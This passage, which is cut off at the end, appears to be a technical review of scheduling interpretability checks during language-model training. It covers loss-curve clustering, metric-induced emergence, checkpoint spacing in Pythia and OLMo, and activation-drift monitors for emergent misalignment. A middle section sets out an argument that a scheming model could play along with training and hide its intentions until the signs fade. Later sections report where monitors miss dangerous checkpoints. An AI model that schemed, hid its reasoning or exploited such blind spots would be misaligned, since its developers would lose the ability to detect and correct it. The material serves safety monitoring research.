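Clustering the ordinary loss curves did not isolate the carries, which made up at most 51 per cent of any cluster. With POLCA, the best cluster was 97 per cent carries and contained about 74 per cent of those that could have been found. In 35.5 per cent of POLCA's clusters, the sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. Clustering the ordinary curves produced no such clusters.

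The choice of directions matters more for the second result than for the first. With random directions, the best cluster was still 90 per cent carries, but only 3 per cent of clusters had a late change. Reporting the best cluster also favours any method that produces many clusters, as POLCA does by clustering separately along each direction. The late changes are therefore the stronger evidence that POLCA finds something the loss curve doesn't show.

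The other test used a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 usable directions, 22 had at least one cluster that fitted a simple grammatical description, such as commas after a parenthetical phrase. Several clusters changed abruptly along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Clusters based on the ordinary loss changed abruptly only very early in training. The researchers refined the labels by hand and, unlike with the carries, had no known correct answers to check them against.

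Some of these may not count as transitions. If the loss on a token falls smoothly despite an abrupt change along one direction, changes along others must partly offset the abrupt one, and the model's prediction for that token may have improved gradually throughout. A researcher would still have to examine the model before and after the abrupt change to show that a new mechanism had formed.

Researchers also can't yet use POLCA to decide when to check a live run. It builds its directions from checkpoints throughout training and discards any direction along which the average loss has risen by the end, so the published procedure only works once the run is over. It also needs closely spaced checkpoints. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues calculated the curves every 20 steps according to the text, or every 5 according to a table in the appendix. They expect a weaker signal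 in larger models, where checkpoints would have to be further apart. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the weights change more between checkpoints.

A simpler alternative during a live run is to record a separate loss for each kind of text, which works for some skills. In the addition experiment, loss curves differed clearly between the four digit positions but not between digits with and without a carry, so separate curves would not have clearly shown when the model learned to carry.

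### Jumps produced by the metric

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this about reports that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found that many of these jumps became mostly smooth curves under continuous measures, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

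In the simplest case, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a score rises gradually but a benchmark reports only whether it has passed a threshold, so the benchmark jumps from 0 to 1 without any sudden change in the score. Requiring a whole answer to be right has a similar effect. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, that chance rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent, which looks like no progress. As *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, it rises to 35 per cent.

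The strict score is still a valid measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the right measure also depends on what counts as mastering the task, and an answer to an addition problem is wrong if even one digit is wrong. But the strict score is a poor guide to how quickly the model itself changed.

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so the researchers also measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the probabilities. All three measures began to improve once the training loss fell below about the same level. This is evidence of a real turning point, but a plot against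 loss doesn't show how many training steps the change took.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into separate groups, some much better than others. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation for them.

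The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of models on twelve standard benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. However, the re-analysis compared finished models, and a smooth trend across models is weak evidence of how abruptly any one of them learned.

The distinction affects how many checks an examiner needs, since widely spaced checks are enough only when the underlying quantity changes gradually. In that case, the step at which it crosses a threshold has no special importance. Internal measures, like benchmarks, can make a gradual change look sudden. With Xu's threshold of 50 for induction heads, a slow rise from 49 to 51 would be counted as a new head. Keeping the raw scores avoids this and can also reveal a change before the score reaches the threshold.

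### Scheming that is visible only partway through

A short-lived state matters little for safety if the finished model has really lost it. It would be more worrying if a bad disposition lasted while the evidence for it faded. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in a 2026 post that this could happen with scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

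The argument starts from two conditions a scheming model would have to meet to pass its final tests. It would have to misbehave only when its developers had no effective oversight, and its reasoning would have to be obscure enough that they couldn't work out how it would act in other situations. If either condition fails, they can detect the scheming.

The next premise is that a model would develop this combination during training, since it is unlikely to work out both a stable goal and an accurate picture of its oversight from scratch after deployment. The post considers reinforcement learning on long tasks the most likely source. A model with a goal of its own might discover that it earns more reward by playing along with training, and each success would reinforce the strategy. Another possibility is that training brings out a broadly malicious character already present in the pretrained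 model. The post considers scheming unlikely to arise in pretraining itself.

Early scheming should then be visible. Playing along with training is difficult at first, so the model would have to work through some of it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. A model with a malicious character would also behave badly in other ways before it had learned what its overseers could detect. As partial support, the author cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their models reason about how they are being graded, and more so as training proceeds.

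The last premise is that further training would remove these signs. Whenever the developers caught and penalised bad behaviour, the model would learn more about when it was safe to misbehave. Reasoning it used often could become automatic, especially if training rewarded shorter answers. Developers who noticed alarming reasoning might also train on more innocent-looking examples, which could change the wording but not the disposition. The author concludes from these premises that outside assessors should examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developers' responses to warning signs, as well as the final model.

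The post gives a probability of more than about 50 per cent that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect at the end. It expresses less confidence that written reasoning would fade than that bad behaviour would. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in ordinary development, so nobody knows quite how to test for one. The evidence on fading is thin. The post notes that in one of Apollo's evaluations, GPT-5.6 mentioned that it was being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because it recognised the tests too easily to need to spell it out. But these are two different models, not two stages of one run. The reports about grading show that such reasoning can be visible, but they describe it increasing during training, which doesn't support the claim that it later fades.

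Scheming might also be undetectable from beginning to end. The author accepts that examining intermediate checkpoints would then be no better than examining the final one. Or scheming might still be detectable at the end, because the model makes mistakes or its reasoning stays readable. Final tests would then be enough to prevent the model's release, though discovering the scheming earlier could save the developers from continuing a bad run.

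Better interpretability could also weaken the argument. The author expects behaviour and written reasoning to become less revealing, but gives no reason to expect the same of the model's activations. No existing internal check can reliably recognise a schemer. If one could, it would work on the final checkpoint, and the author says the whole concern would then disappear.

The post doesn't estimate how long scheming would stay visible, which anyone planning a schedule needs to know. That period, rather than how long the disposition lasts, would be *w* in the formula above. If the evidence is in what the model writes, developers can avoid missing it by saving the model's answers during reinforcement learning, since these exist for every step and an assessor can search them later. Finding evidence in the activations requires a checkpoint from the period when scheming was visible.

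## Fixed schedules: even, dense early and logarithmic

A fixed schedule is a list of training steps to check, chosen before the run starts, so it needs no monitoring between checks. The main decision is how to divide a limited number of checks between the first few thousand steps, when induction heads and much else form, and the much longer remainder of the run.

### Three ways to space the checks

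Even spacing leaves the same number of steps between checks. In a run of *T* steps with a budget of *n* checks, check number *k* comes at step

*t*ₖ = *kT*/*n*.

Logarithmic spacing puts each check at a fixed multiple *r* of the previous step. If the first check comes at step *t*₁ and the last at step *T*, then

*t*ₖ = *t*₁*r*^(*k*−1), where *r* = (*T*/*t*₁)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The examiner has to choose a *t*₁ above 0, because any multiple of 0 is still 0. Examining the untrained model requires adding step 0 separately. A hybrid schedule uses logarithmic spacing early in the run and even spacing after that.

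With ten checks, a run of 100,000 steps and a first logarithmic check at step 100, *r* is about 2.15. The three schedules are:

| Schedule | Steps checked |
|---|---|
| Even | 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and so on to 100,000 |
| Logarithmic | 100, 215, 464, 1,000, 2,154, 4,642, 10,000, 21,544, 46,416, 100,000 |
| Hybrid | 100, 316, 1,000, 3,162, 10,000, 28,000, 46,000, 64,000, 82,000, 100,000 |

Suppose one persistent transition happens at step 700 and another at step 75,000. Even spacing places each within a 10,000-step interval. That is reasonable for the second, but it only narrows the first to the first tenth of the run. Logarithmic spacing places the first between steps 464 and 1,000 and the second between steps 46,416 and 100,000. The upper limit is 2.15 times the lower one in both cases, so logarithmic spacing gives constant relative precision, whereas even spacing gives constant absolute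 precision.

By the earlier formula, a perfect check catches a transient state lasting *w* steps in a gap of *D* steps with probability *w*/*D*:

| | Even | Logarithmic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap around step 700 | 10,000 steps | 536 steps | 684 steps |
| Chance of catching a 300-step state there | 3% | 56% | 44% |
| Gap around step 75,000 | 10,000 steps | 53,584 steps | 18,000 steps |
| Chance of catching a 5,000-step state there | 50% | 9% | 28% |

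The hybrid is nearly as good as logarithmic spacing early in training and three times as good later. Whether it is the best compromise depends on where transitions are likely to occur.

Logarithmic spacing needs only 74 checks between steps 100 and 100,000 to keep every gap under 10 per cent of the step where it begins. Even spacing with the same precision at step 100 would need a check every 10 steps, or about 10,000 checks. But the last gap in the logarithmic schedule is about 9,000 steps wide, so a state lasting 1,000 steps near the end of the run would probably go unnoticed.

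### Pythia and the gap around induction

Pythia has the best-known hybrid schedule. The team saved every model at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. That makes 11 early checkpoints and 143 evenly spaced ones. The team added the early ones later, in April 2023, when it retrained all the models with a uniform batch size.

Induction shows why the early checkpoints were worth adding. Howe tested five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million weights, on random sequences that repeat. At step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, the best previous-token head already scored 0.37, about ten times its baseline. The best induction score was only 0.019, and the models gained only 0.022 nats from the repetition. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the induction score was 0.93 and the gain was 9.7 nats.

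Without the early checkpoints, the first one available would already have contained both kinds of head, and there would have been no way to tell which formed first. The early checkpoints show the order, but not how quickly induction rose, because the whole rise fell within a single gap of 488 steps. It could have taken all 488 steps or only 20. Extending the doubling sequence would not have helped, because its next step is 1,024. Spacing the checkpoints by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2 would have put seven of them inside the gap.

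All five sets of checkpoints show induction appearing in this same gap, between steps 512 and 1,000. Howe considers this consistent with the theory that batch size and context length determine the timing, since the five share both. But the checkpoints are too far apart for the agreement to be very informative. In Howe's thirty small models, the slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest to acquire induction. In Pythia, step 1,000 is 1.95 times step 512, so a 1.31-fold spread could fit inside the gap unnoticed.

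More runs would help only a little. *PolyPythias*, EleutherAI's extension of Pythia, adds nine random seeds for each of five model sizes. The new runs have the same 154 checkpoints as the originals, so they could show whether any seed acquires induction before step 512 or after step 1,000, but not how the seeds differ between those steps.

Other public collections have wider gaps at this stage. In the first generation of OLMo, Howe found a previous-token head and a weak copying ability at 8 billion tokens. The gain of 0.71 nats was below the 2-nat threshold for counting the ability as present, but the model passed that threshold by the next checkpoint tested, at 12 billion. The 8-billion-token checkpoint happened to be saved while the change was apparently under way, but in OLMo-2 the whole change falls within the 20-billion-token gap described earlier.

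The evenly spaced part of Pythia's schedule is useful for tracking changes later in training. In Pythia-70m, the induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36, at about 67 billion tokens (step 32,000). Checkpoints every 1,000 steps let a researcher follow this decline closely, whereas a doubling schedule would have no checks between steps 16,384 and 32,768. A researcher who stopped testing for induction once it had formed would have missed the decline entirely.

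### What the earliest checkpoints add

Researchers rarely measure what they would have missed by starting later. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides one such comparison. It studies the readout, the matrix that converts a model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The method resembles a crosscoder, but it finds features in the readout's weights rather than in activations. It follows these features across 32 checkpoints.

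In Pythia 1B, 24 per cent of these features peaked early in training and then faded. When the researchers left out every checkpoint before step 256 and refitted the dictionary, the figure dropped to 0.02 per cent. Step 256 is less than 0.2 per cent of the way through the run, so even a schedule that starts very early can miss an entire class of features. It is less clear how much this class matters, and the proportions change with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. He and colleagues suggest that the fading features may be left over from when the model predicts tokens mainly by how common they are.

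The same study found that the readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models tested. It also tested whether the readout separated 35 broad categories of words, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the separation improved most between steps 128 and 1,000 for 33 of these categories. With a check every 1,000 steps, nearly all of this improvement would be over by the first check.

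Early checks may also need to examine the model's activations as well as its outputs. He et al. gave Pythia 6.9B prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". By step 512, a linear probe on the activations could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between the two verbs was still at chance. Output checks alone, however closely spaced, would have dated the model's grasp of grammatical number too late.

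Logarithmic spacing also limits which differences between runs a researcher can detect. He et al. trained four small models to see what controls the timing of the readout. Each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate halved the step at which the typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. In another run they halved the warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate rises, from 1,430 steps to 715, and the typical feature still peaked at step 64. But the checkpoints at this stage came at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, so a 20 per cent shift in the peak could easily have gone undetected. The researchers say only that the timing did not change on their grid of checkpoints.

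### Choosing snapshots for crosscoders

Because a crosscoder's computing cost grows with the number of checkpoints, researchers who use one have to commit to a short list.

Ge and colleagues took only 12 of their 32 Pythia checkpoints from after step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000 and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. The early checkpoints showed two groups of features. Some existed in the untrained model, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same point, the directions that represented features changed so much that they were almost perpendicular to their earlier directions.

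Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was modest (0.31).

The late induction features seem to conflict with Howe's finding that induction was in place by step 1,000, but Howe scored attention heads in small models, whereas Ge and colleagues counted features in one middle layer of Pythia 6.9B. Perhaps working induction heads form first and the model then develops many specialised features that rely on them. In any case, a head score that has levelled off is not good evidence that induction has finished developing.

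An uneven schedule can also distort statistics. Ge and colleagues report that most features, once formed, persist for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots. But 20 of the 32 snapshots come from the first 7 per cent of the run. A feature that formed at step 14,000 and lasted to the end would be present for 90 per cent of training but appear in only 12 snapshots, or 38 per cent. Measurements of how long features last should weight each snapshot by the number of steps it represents.

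Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, chose their snapshots by looking for changes first. They tested many checkpoints of three models on subject–verb agreement and compared the activations in a middle layer at every pair of checkpoints. They then picked four checkpoints per model, around the points where accuracy or activations shifted most:

| Model | Snapshots chosen, by tokens seen |
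|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to over 90 per cent between the first and third of these snapshots. In OLMo, accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens.

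Two features in Pythia show what a middle snapshot can add. For each feature, the researchers estimated how its contribution to subject–verb agreement was divided among the snapshots at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. One feature, which responds to "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Someone who compared only the first and last snapshots would have concluded that it mattered throughout. Another, which responds to compound nouns, contributed only at the 4-billion-token snapshot, so the same comparison would have missed it. The timing is still imprecise, because the gap between the last two snapshots covers 94 per cent of Pythia's training. The compound-noun feature could have mattered for a small part of that time or most of it.

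Like the Bau Lab's advice, this way of choosing snapshots suits a finished run better than a live one. During a live run, the quick measurements that Bayazit and colleagues used to find the shifts could still be used to trigger checks, rather than to set a fixed schedule.

### Where dense early sampling fails

Dense early sampling assumes that important changes become slower or less frequent as training goes on, which is not always true. *Pythia* reports a change after step 65,000, 45 per cent of the way through training. From then on, models with at least 2.8 billion weights were more accurate on tasks whose key terms occurred often in the training data. Earlier checkpoints did not show this relationship, and the smaller models mostly did not show it at any point.

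Some published selections of Pythia checkpoints may suit what the studies measured but would be poor schedules for finding unexpected changes late in a run. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) uses steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, chosen to span orders of magnitude. The gap between the last two covers 63 per cent of the run, and another 30 per cent comes after the final checkpoint. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses 18 checkpoints, with seven at or before step 512 and only two after step 50,000.

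A modest number of evenly spaced checks may be enough for a quantity that changes slowly throughout training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of concepts that people can understand, such as topics, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained models using amounts of compute that differed by up to a thousandfold. With more compute, the models predicted concepts more accurately, relied on them more when choosing their output, and learned concepts that matched human labels more closely. Results from small models predicted three of the four interpretability measures for Steerling-8B within tight bounds.

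Steerling-8B's pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens, so a check every 50 billion tokens gives 24 readings. That would be plenty for the measures that rise steadily from small runs to large ones if they rose as steadily within a run, but the comparison between runs doesn't establish that they do. The schedule also misses the opening stage, because its first reading comes after about 24 times as much text as the small Pythia models needed to acquire induction.

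Changes that the engineers make themselves are a more predictable problem. Madsen and colleagues followed pretraining with 150 billion tokens of a mixture richer in code and mathematics. In a smaller experiment of this kind, the Pythia team retrained some models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7 or 21 per cent of the data, which reduced measured gender bias. The 7 per cent version changes the data at about step 133,000. A doubling schedule would check the model at step 131,072, shortly before the change, and not again until the end of training, about 10,000 steps after it.

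Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are even harder to cover with logarithmic spacing that counts from the start of pretraining. If checks come at each doubling of the step count, the next check after step 143,000 is at step 286,000. A reinforcement learning phase of 5,000 steps would then have no checks, although Apollo Research argues that scheming is most likely to develop during that phase.

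### Restarting the dense spacing

The usual remedy is to restart the logarithmic schedule whenever training changes. If the change happens at step *s*, the checks come at *s* + *d*, where the distance *d* grows by a roughly constant factor from one check to the next. As at the start of the run, nobody knows whether the model will respond within one step or several hundred, and a few checks at growing distances cover both possibilities.

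Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, used this kind of spacing on a network that learns to represent photographs without labels. A student network learns to match a teacher, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's past weights. After two normal passes through the data, Yang altered the training and calculated an indicator from the network's activations 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps later.

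In one version, Yang removed the slow averaging, and the indicator jumped within a single step. In another, Yang made the training batches much smaller, and by 25 steps the indicator clearly differed from that of the unaltered run, while the training loss differed by no more than normal noise. Eight evenly spaced checks over the same 500 steps would have started at about step 63, after both responses had begun. Yang ran each alteration only once and set the threshold for a clear difference after seeing the data.

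Training an interpretability tool also starts from scratch. In another experiment, Yang trained sparse autoencoders for 20,000 steps on activations from a fixed Pythia model and saved about 55 checkpoints. The experiment tested how early one could predict which features would end up responding to a single part of speech, such as nouns. The correlation between early and final scores was 0.06 at step 178, 0.16 at step 261, 0.31 at step 464 and 0.41 at step 1,000. If the 55 checkpoints had been evenly spaced, they would have come every 364 steps, with only one before step 464.

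Suppose engineers training a large language model, with a check every 1,000 steps, plan to switch to a new data mixture at step 113,000. They could save a baseline checkpoint immediately before the switch, then eight more at Yang's distances, from step 113,001 to step 113,500, before returning to the usual spacing. For a model with 12 billion weights, the nine checkpoints would take up 216 GB. Training a sparse autoencoder on each would take 180 A100-hours in total, using the earlier estimate of 20 A100-hours per autoencoder.

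An examiner can reduce that by inspecting the baseline and the last of the eight checkpoints first, then inspecting the others only if those two differ, but this may miss a transient state in between. For a change that worries the developers, such as the start of reinforcement learning, it makes sense to run at least a linear probe on all nine, since that takes only seconds of GPU time.

Restarting the schedule of checks is straightforward when a change happens at a single, known step. A gradually falling learning rate has no such step, but one option is to restart when the fall begins and add a check each time the rate halves. It can also be hard to tell whether a scheduled change caused what the checks reveal. Pythia's warmup ended at step 1,430, while the readout was reorganising, so the warmup is a plausible cause, but halving the warmup in He and colleagues' small models did not visibly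 move the timing. Closely spaced checks can show what followed an event, but showing that the event caused it requires a second run without the event.

Restarts don't help detect transitions that happen without a planned change, such as the one in Pythia after step 65,000. The evenly spaced checks have to catch those, so an examiner who adds restarts should not compensate by removing most of the evenly spaced checks late in the run.

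### Milestones in rules

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Under the code, companies with the most capable models should run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at suitable trigger points, in addition to full risk assessments. The companies define these points and can base them on elapsed time, training compute or the stage of development, among other things. A company could therefore comply by spacing these evaluations evenly or logarithmically, or by running one at each new phase of training.

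Some developers' early safety policies scheduled evaluations by growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for a sixfold one. All three companies have since rewritten these policies, so the multiples are better treated as examples of a method than as current commitments.

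A rule set in multiples of compute is a logarithmic schedule with a large *r*, and it has the same weakness late in a run. Up to half of a run's compute can fall between two tests under a twofold rule, three-quarters under a fourfold rule, and five-sixths under a sixfold rule. If a fourfold rule placed a test at the end of Pythia's training, the previous test would be at step 35,750, well before the change after step 65,000.

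Anthropic's policy also required an evaluation every three months, which adds even spacing in calendar time. This helps when a company keeps fine-tuning a finished model, because fine-tuning uses so little compute that it might never reach the next multiple. It doesn't help within a short run like that of Pythia 12B, which took only about 12 days to train.

These rules concern tests of what a model can do, and none of the three early policies required anyone to examine the model's activations. A developer could run internal checks at the same points, but multiples of compute would not reliably show when fine-tuning or reinforcement learning changes a model. The European code allows trigger points tied to the stage of development, which would put a check at each of those changes.

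## Activation drift and other cheap signals

The alternative to a fixed schedule is to run the compute-intensive checks only when a signal that takes little compute triggers them. Candidate signals include the training loss, which the program computes anyway, and measures of how the model's activations are changing. The most detailed comparison of such signals used short fine-tuning runs, so there is much less evidence about how well they would work in pretraining.

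### Measuring activation drift

To measure activation drift, an examiner picks a layer and a fixed set of prompts. At step *k*, the examiner runs the prompts through the model, records one activation vector for each (typically at the last token) and averages them to get *h̄*ₖ. The drift is the change in this average since a reference step, here step 0:

Δ*h̄*ₖ = *h̄*ₖ − *h̄*₀.

This vector has thousands of components, so the examiner needs a summary. One option is its length, ‖Δ*h̄*ₖ‖. Another is its projection on a chosen unit vector *d*, Δ*h̄*ₖ · *d*, which measures only movement along *d* and keeps the sign. If activations had just two components and the first tracked honesty, shifts of (−4, 3) and (0, 5) would both have length 5, but only (−4, 3) would mean the model had become less honest.

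Activations also differ in size from model to model. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found an 80-fold range among the models they studied, so they divided each drift by the length of *h̄*₀ before comparing models.

Averaging activations over prompts can hide a change. If the activations for half the prompts move by +2 along some direction and the rest move by −2, the average stays the same. If only one prompt in a hundred is affected, the average moves by a hundredth of that prompt's change.

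The choice of reference step also matters. For fine-tuning, the natural reference is the model before fine-tuning began. Step 0 of pretraining is a random network, and the early reorganisation that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia suggests that a recent checkpoint is a better reference.

Measuring drift takes little compute. By the earlier estimate for Pythia 12B, 115 prompts of 200 tokens would take about 7 A100-seconds, so measuring every 10 steps would add about 0.04 per cent to the compute for pretraining. The proportion is much higher in a small fine-tuning run. Nghiem and colleagues' settings imply about 16 training examples per step, so their models processed 115 monitoring prompts for about every 160 training examples.

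### Loss, weight updates and effective rank

The loss, as explained earlier, averages over so much text that it hides most individual changes.

The weight-update norm measures how far the weights have moved since the reference step. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, taken over the whole model or for each layer. It requires no prompts, but it counts every change equally, whether or not the change affects the model's behaviour. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, where *y* had no effect on the loss, a large change in *y* would raise the norm without changing the model's behaviour.

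Effective rank measures how many directions the activations make real use of. The examiner collects activations from many texts, computes their covariance and finds the share *p*ᵢ of the total variance that lies along each principal direction. The effective rank is then

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

The result is 2 if two directions have half the variance each, and about 1.4 if one has 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent.

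Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank across the public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2. While the loss kept falling, effective rank fell sharply during warmup, grew two- to threefold, then fell again. During the growth, Pythia's predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in its training data more closely. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during the second fall. Effective rank therefore provides information that the loss curve does not.

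Effective rank would be hard to use as an alarm, though. Li and colleagues reproduced its rise and fall in a very simple model trained to predict classes, provided that some classes were much more common than others and that the model had fewer internal dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for ordinary language models, so a rise or fall in effective rank may be a routine part of pretraining. In later phases of training, supervised fine-tuning raised effective rank in the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3.1, and reinforcement learning lowered it. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

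Effective rank also needs about 10,000 samples, more than drift does. Adding the same vector to every activation produces drift but leaves the effective rank unchanged, because covariance depends only on differences from the mean. Changes that cancel out in the mean don't register as drift, but they may still alter the effective rank.

One of Li and colleagues' tests also suggests that drift length can miss important changes. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia 1B's accuracy on science questions fell from 84 to 23 per cent, about chance. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85 per cent. Much of what the model uses lies in directions with little variance, so a large movement along a few dominant directions could hide a small but important one elsewhere.

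### A monitor for misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Testing for it at every checkpoint requires generating and grading many answers, so Nghiem and colleagues studied whether activation drift could replace most of those tests.

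They used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that told the model to show it and five that told it to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with the same 30 questions. To get the trait's direction, they subtracted the average activation under the opposing instructions from the average under the first five and scaled the result to length one. They computed the directions once per model, before fine-tuning, and kept them fixed.

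During fine-tuning, drift was measured every 10 steps on 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain how a neural network learns. Projecting the drift onto the seven directions reduced each checkpoint to seven numbers. The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

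To build an alarm from the seven numbers, the team ran 48 calibration runs, fine-tuning the models on insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary school mathematics or a mixture containing some answers to harmful requests. At each of the 624 resulting checkpoints, the model answered 72 open-ended questions and GPT-4o graded the answers. For each model, they then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The alarm goes off when the prediction exceeds 6 per cent.

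The researchers tested the alarm on three other datasets: number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation. The 36 runs on these datasets had 468 checkpoints. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6 per cent of the graded answers were misaligned. The researchers fitted predictors to other signals in the same way. For each signal, the table shows the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

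| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Weight-update norm, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Main axis of the seven-trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Drift length | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Drift in sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
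| Weight-update norm, whole model | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The main axis is the combination of traits along which the calibration runs differed most. It goes roughly from harmless and helpful to power-seeking and accounts for 78.6 per cent of the variation. An alarm based on this axis alone still missed 41 dangerous checkpoints, while the alarm that used all seven numbers missed 4.

Drift length performed better than its missed rate suggests. Given one dangerous and one safe checkpoint at random, it ranked the dangerous one higher 96 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the seven traits and 76 per cent for the loss. This figure is called the AUC, and chance would give 50 per cent. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous checkpoints but also cause more false alarms.

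The choice of directions mattered. The monitor missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints with seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality, and 43.9 per cent with random directions. The monitor may need fewer than seven directions, since honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone led to the same decisions.

The seven-trait monitor's error rates would probably be higher for a new kind of danger. Two of the three test datasets contained harmful advice, as did one of the calibration datasets. When the researchers left the bad medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85 per cent of dangerous checkpoints on Llama and all of them on Qwen and Gemma.

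Another test suggests that the monitor mainly needs some examples of dangerous checkpoints, whatever their subject. When the team left out all the advice data but added stories endorsing reckless sports, the monitor missed only 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. With neither the advice data nor the sports stories, it missed 68 per cent, and the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma contained no dangerous checkpoints.

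The false alarm rate also depended on the prediction method. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, had a rate of 11.6 per cent with the same seven numbers, and tests within the calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer the random forest. The labels are also somewhat noisy. When all 72 answers are gradable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers is labelled safe, and one more misaligned answer changes the label to dangerous.

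### Why drift length alone misleads

Harmless training can move a model's activations almost as far as harmful training. Nghiem and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning each model on two sets of stories about extreme sports. The two sets had identical prompts, but one endorsed recklessness and the other was safety-conscious.

The seven-trait drift after training on the safe stories was 72 per cent as long as the drift after the reckless ones on Llama, and 65 per cent as long on Qwen. Yet 22 per cent of Llama's answers were misaligned after the reckless stories, and none were after the safe ones. The monitor uses the measurement for each trait separately instead of the overall length of the drift. Across the four models, it gave false alarms at 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, including four of the eight from Qwen.

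A threshold on drift length doesn't transfer from one model to another. Llama's drift after the safe stories was about 0.41 times its original activation length, while Mistral's after the reckless stories was only about 0.23 times, even though 26 per cent of Mistral's answers were misaligned. A threshold low enough to catch Mistral would also have flagged the harmless Llama run.

The length of the drift also doesn't always show how far a dangerous change has progressed. With LoRA, drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, it had levelled off by the first measurement, within the first 10 steps. In that case, an alarm based on length would go off almost immediately and give little information about later changes.

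Long harmless runs can cause false alarms because drift keeps accumulating. During 626 steps of training on ordinary instruction-following data, an alarm based only on the main axis went off at about 69 per cent of checkpoints, although the models stayed below the danger threshold. The right alarm threshold therefore depends on how long training has lasted.

### Little advance warning

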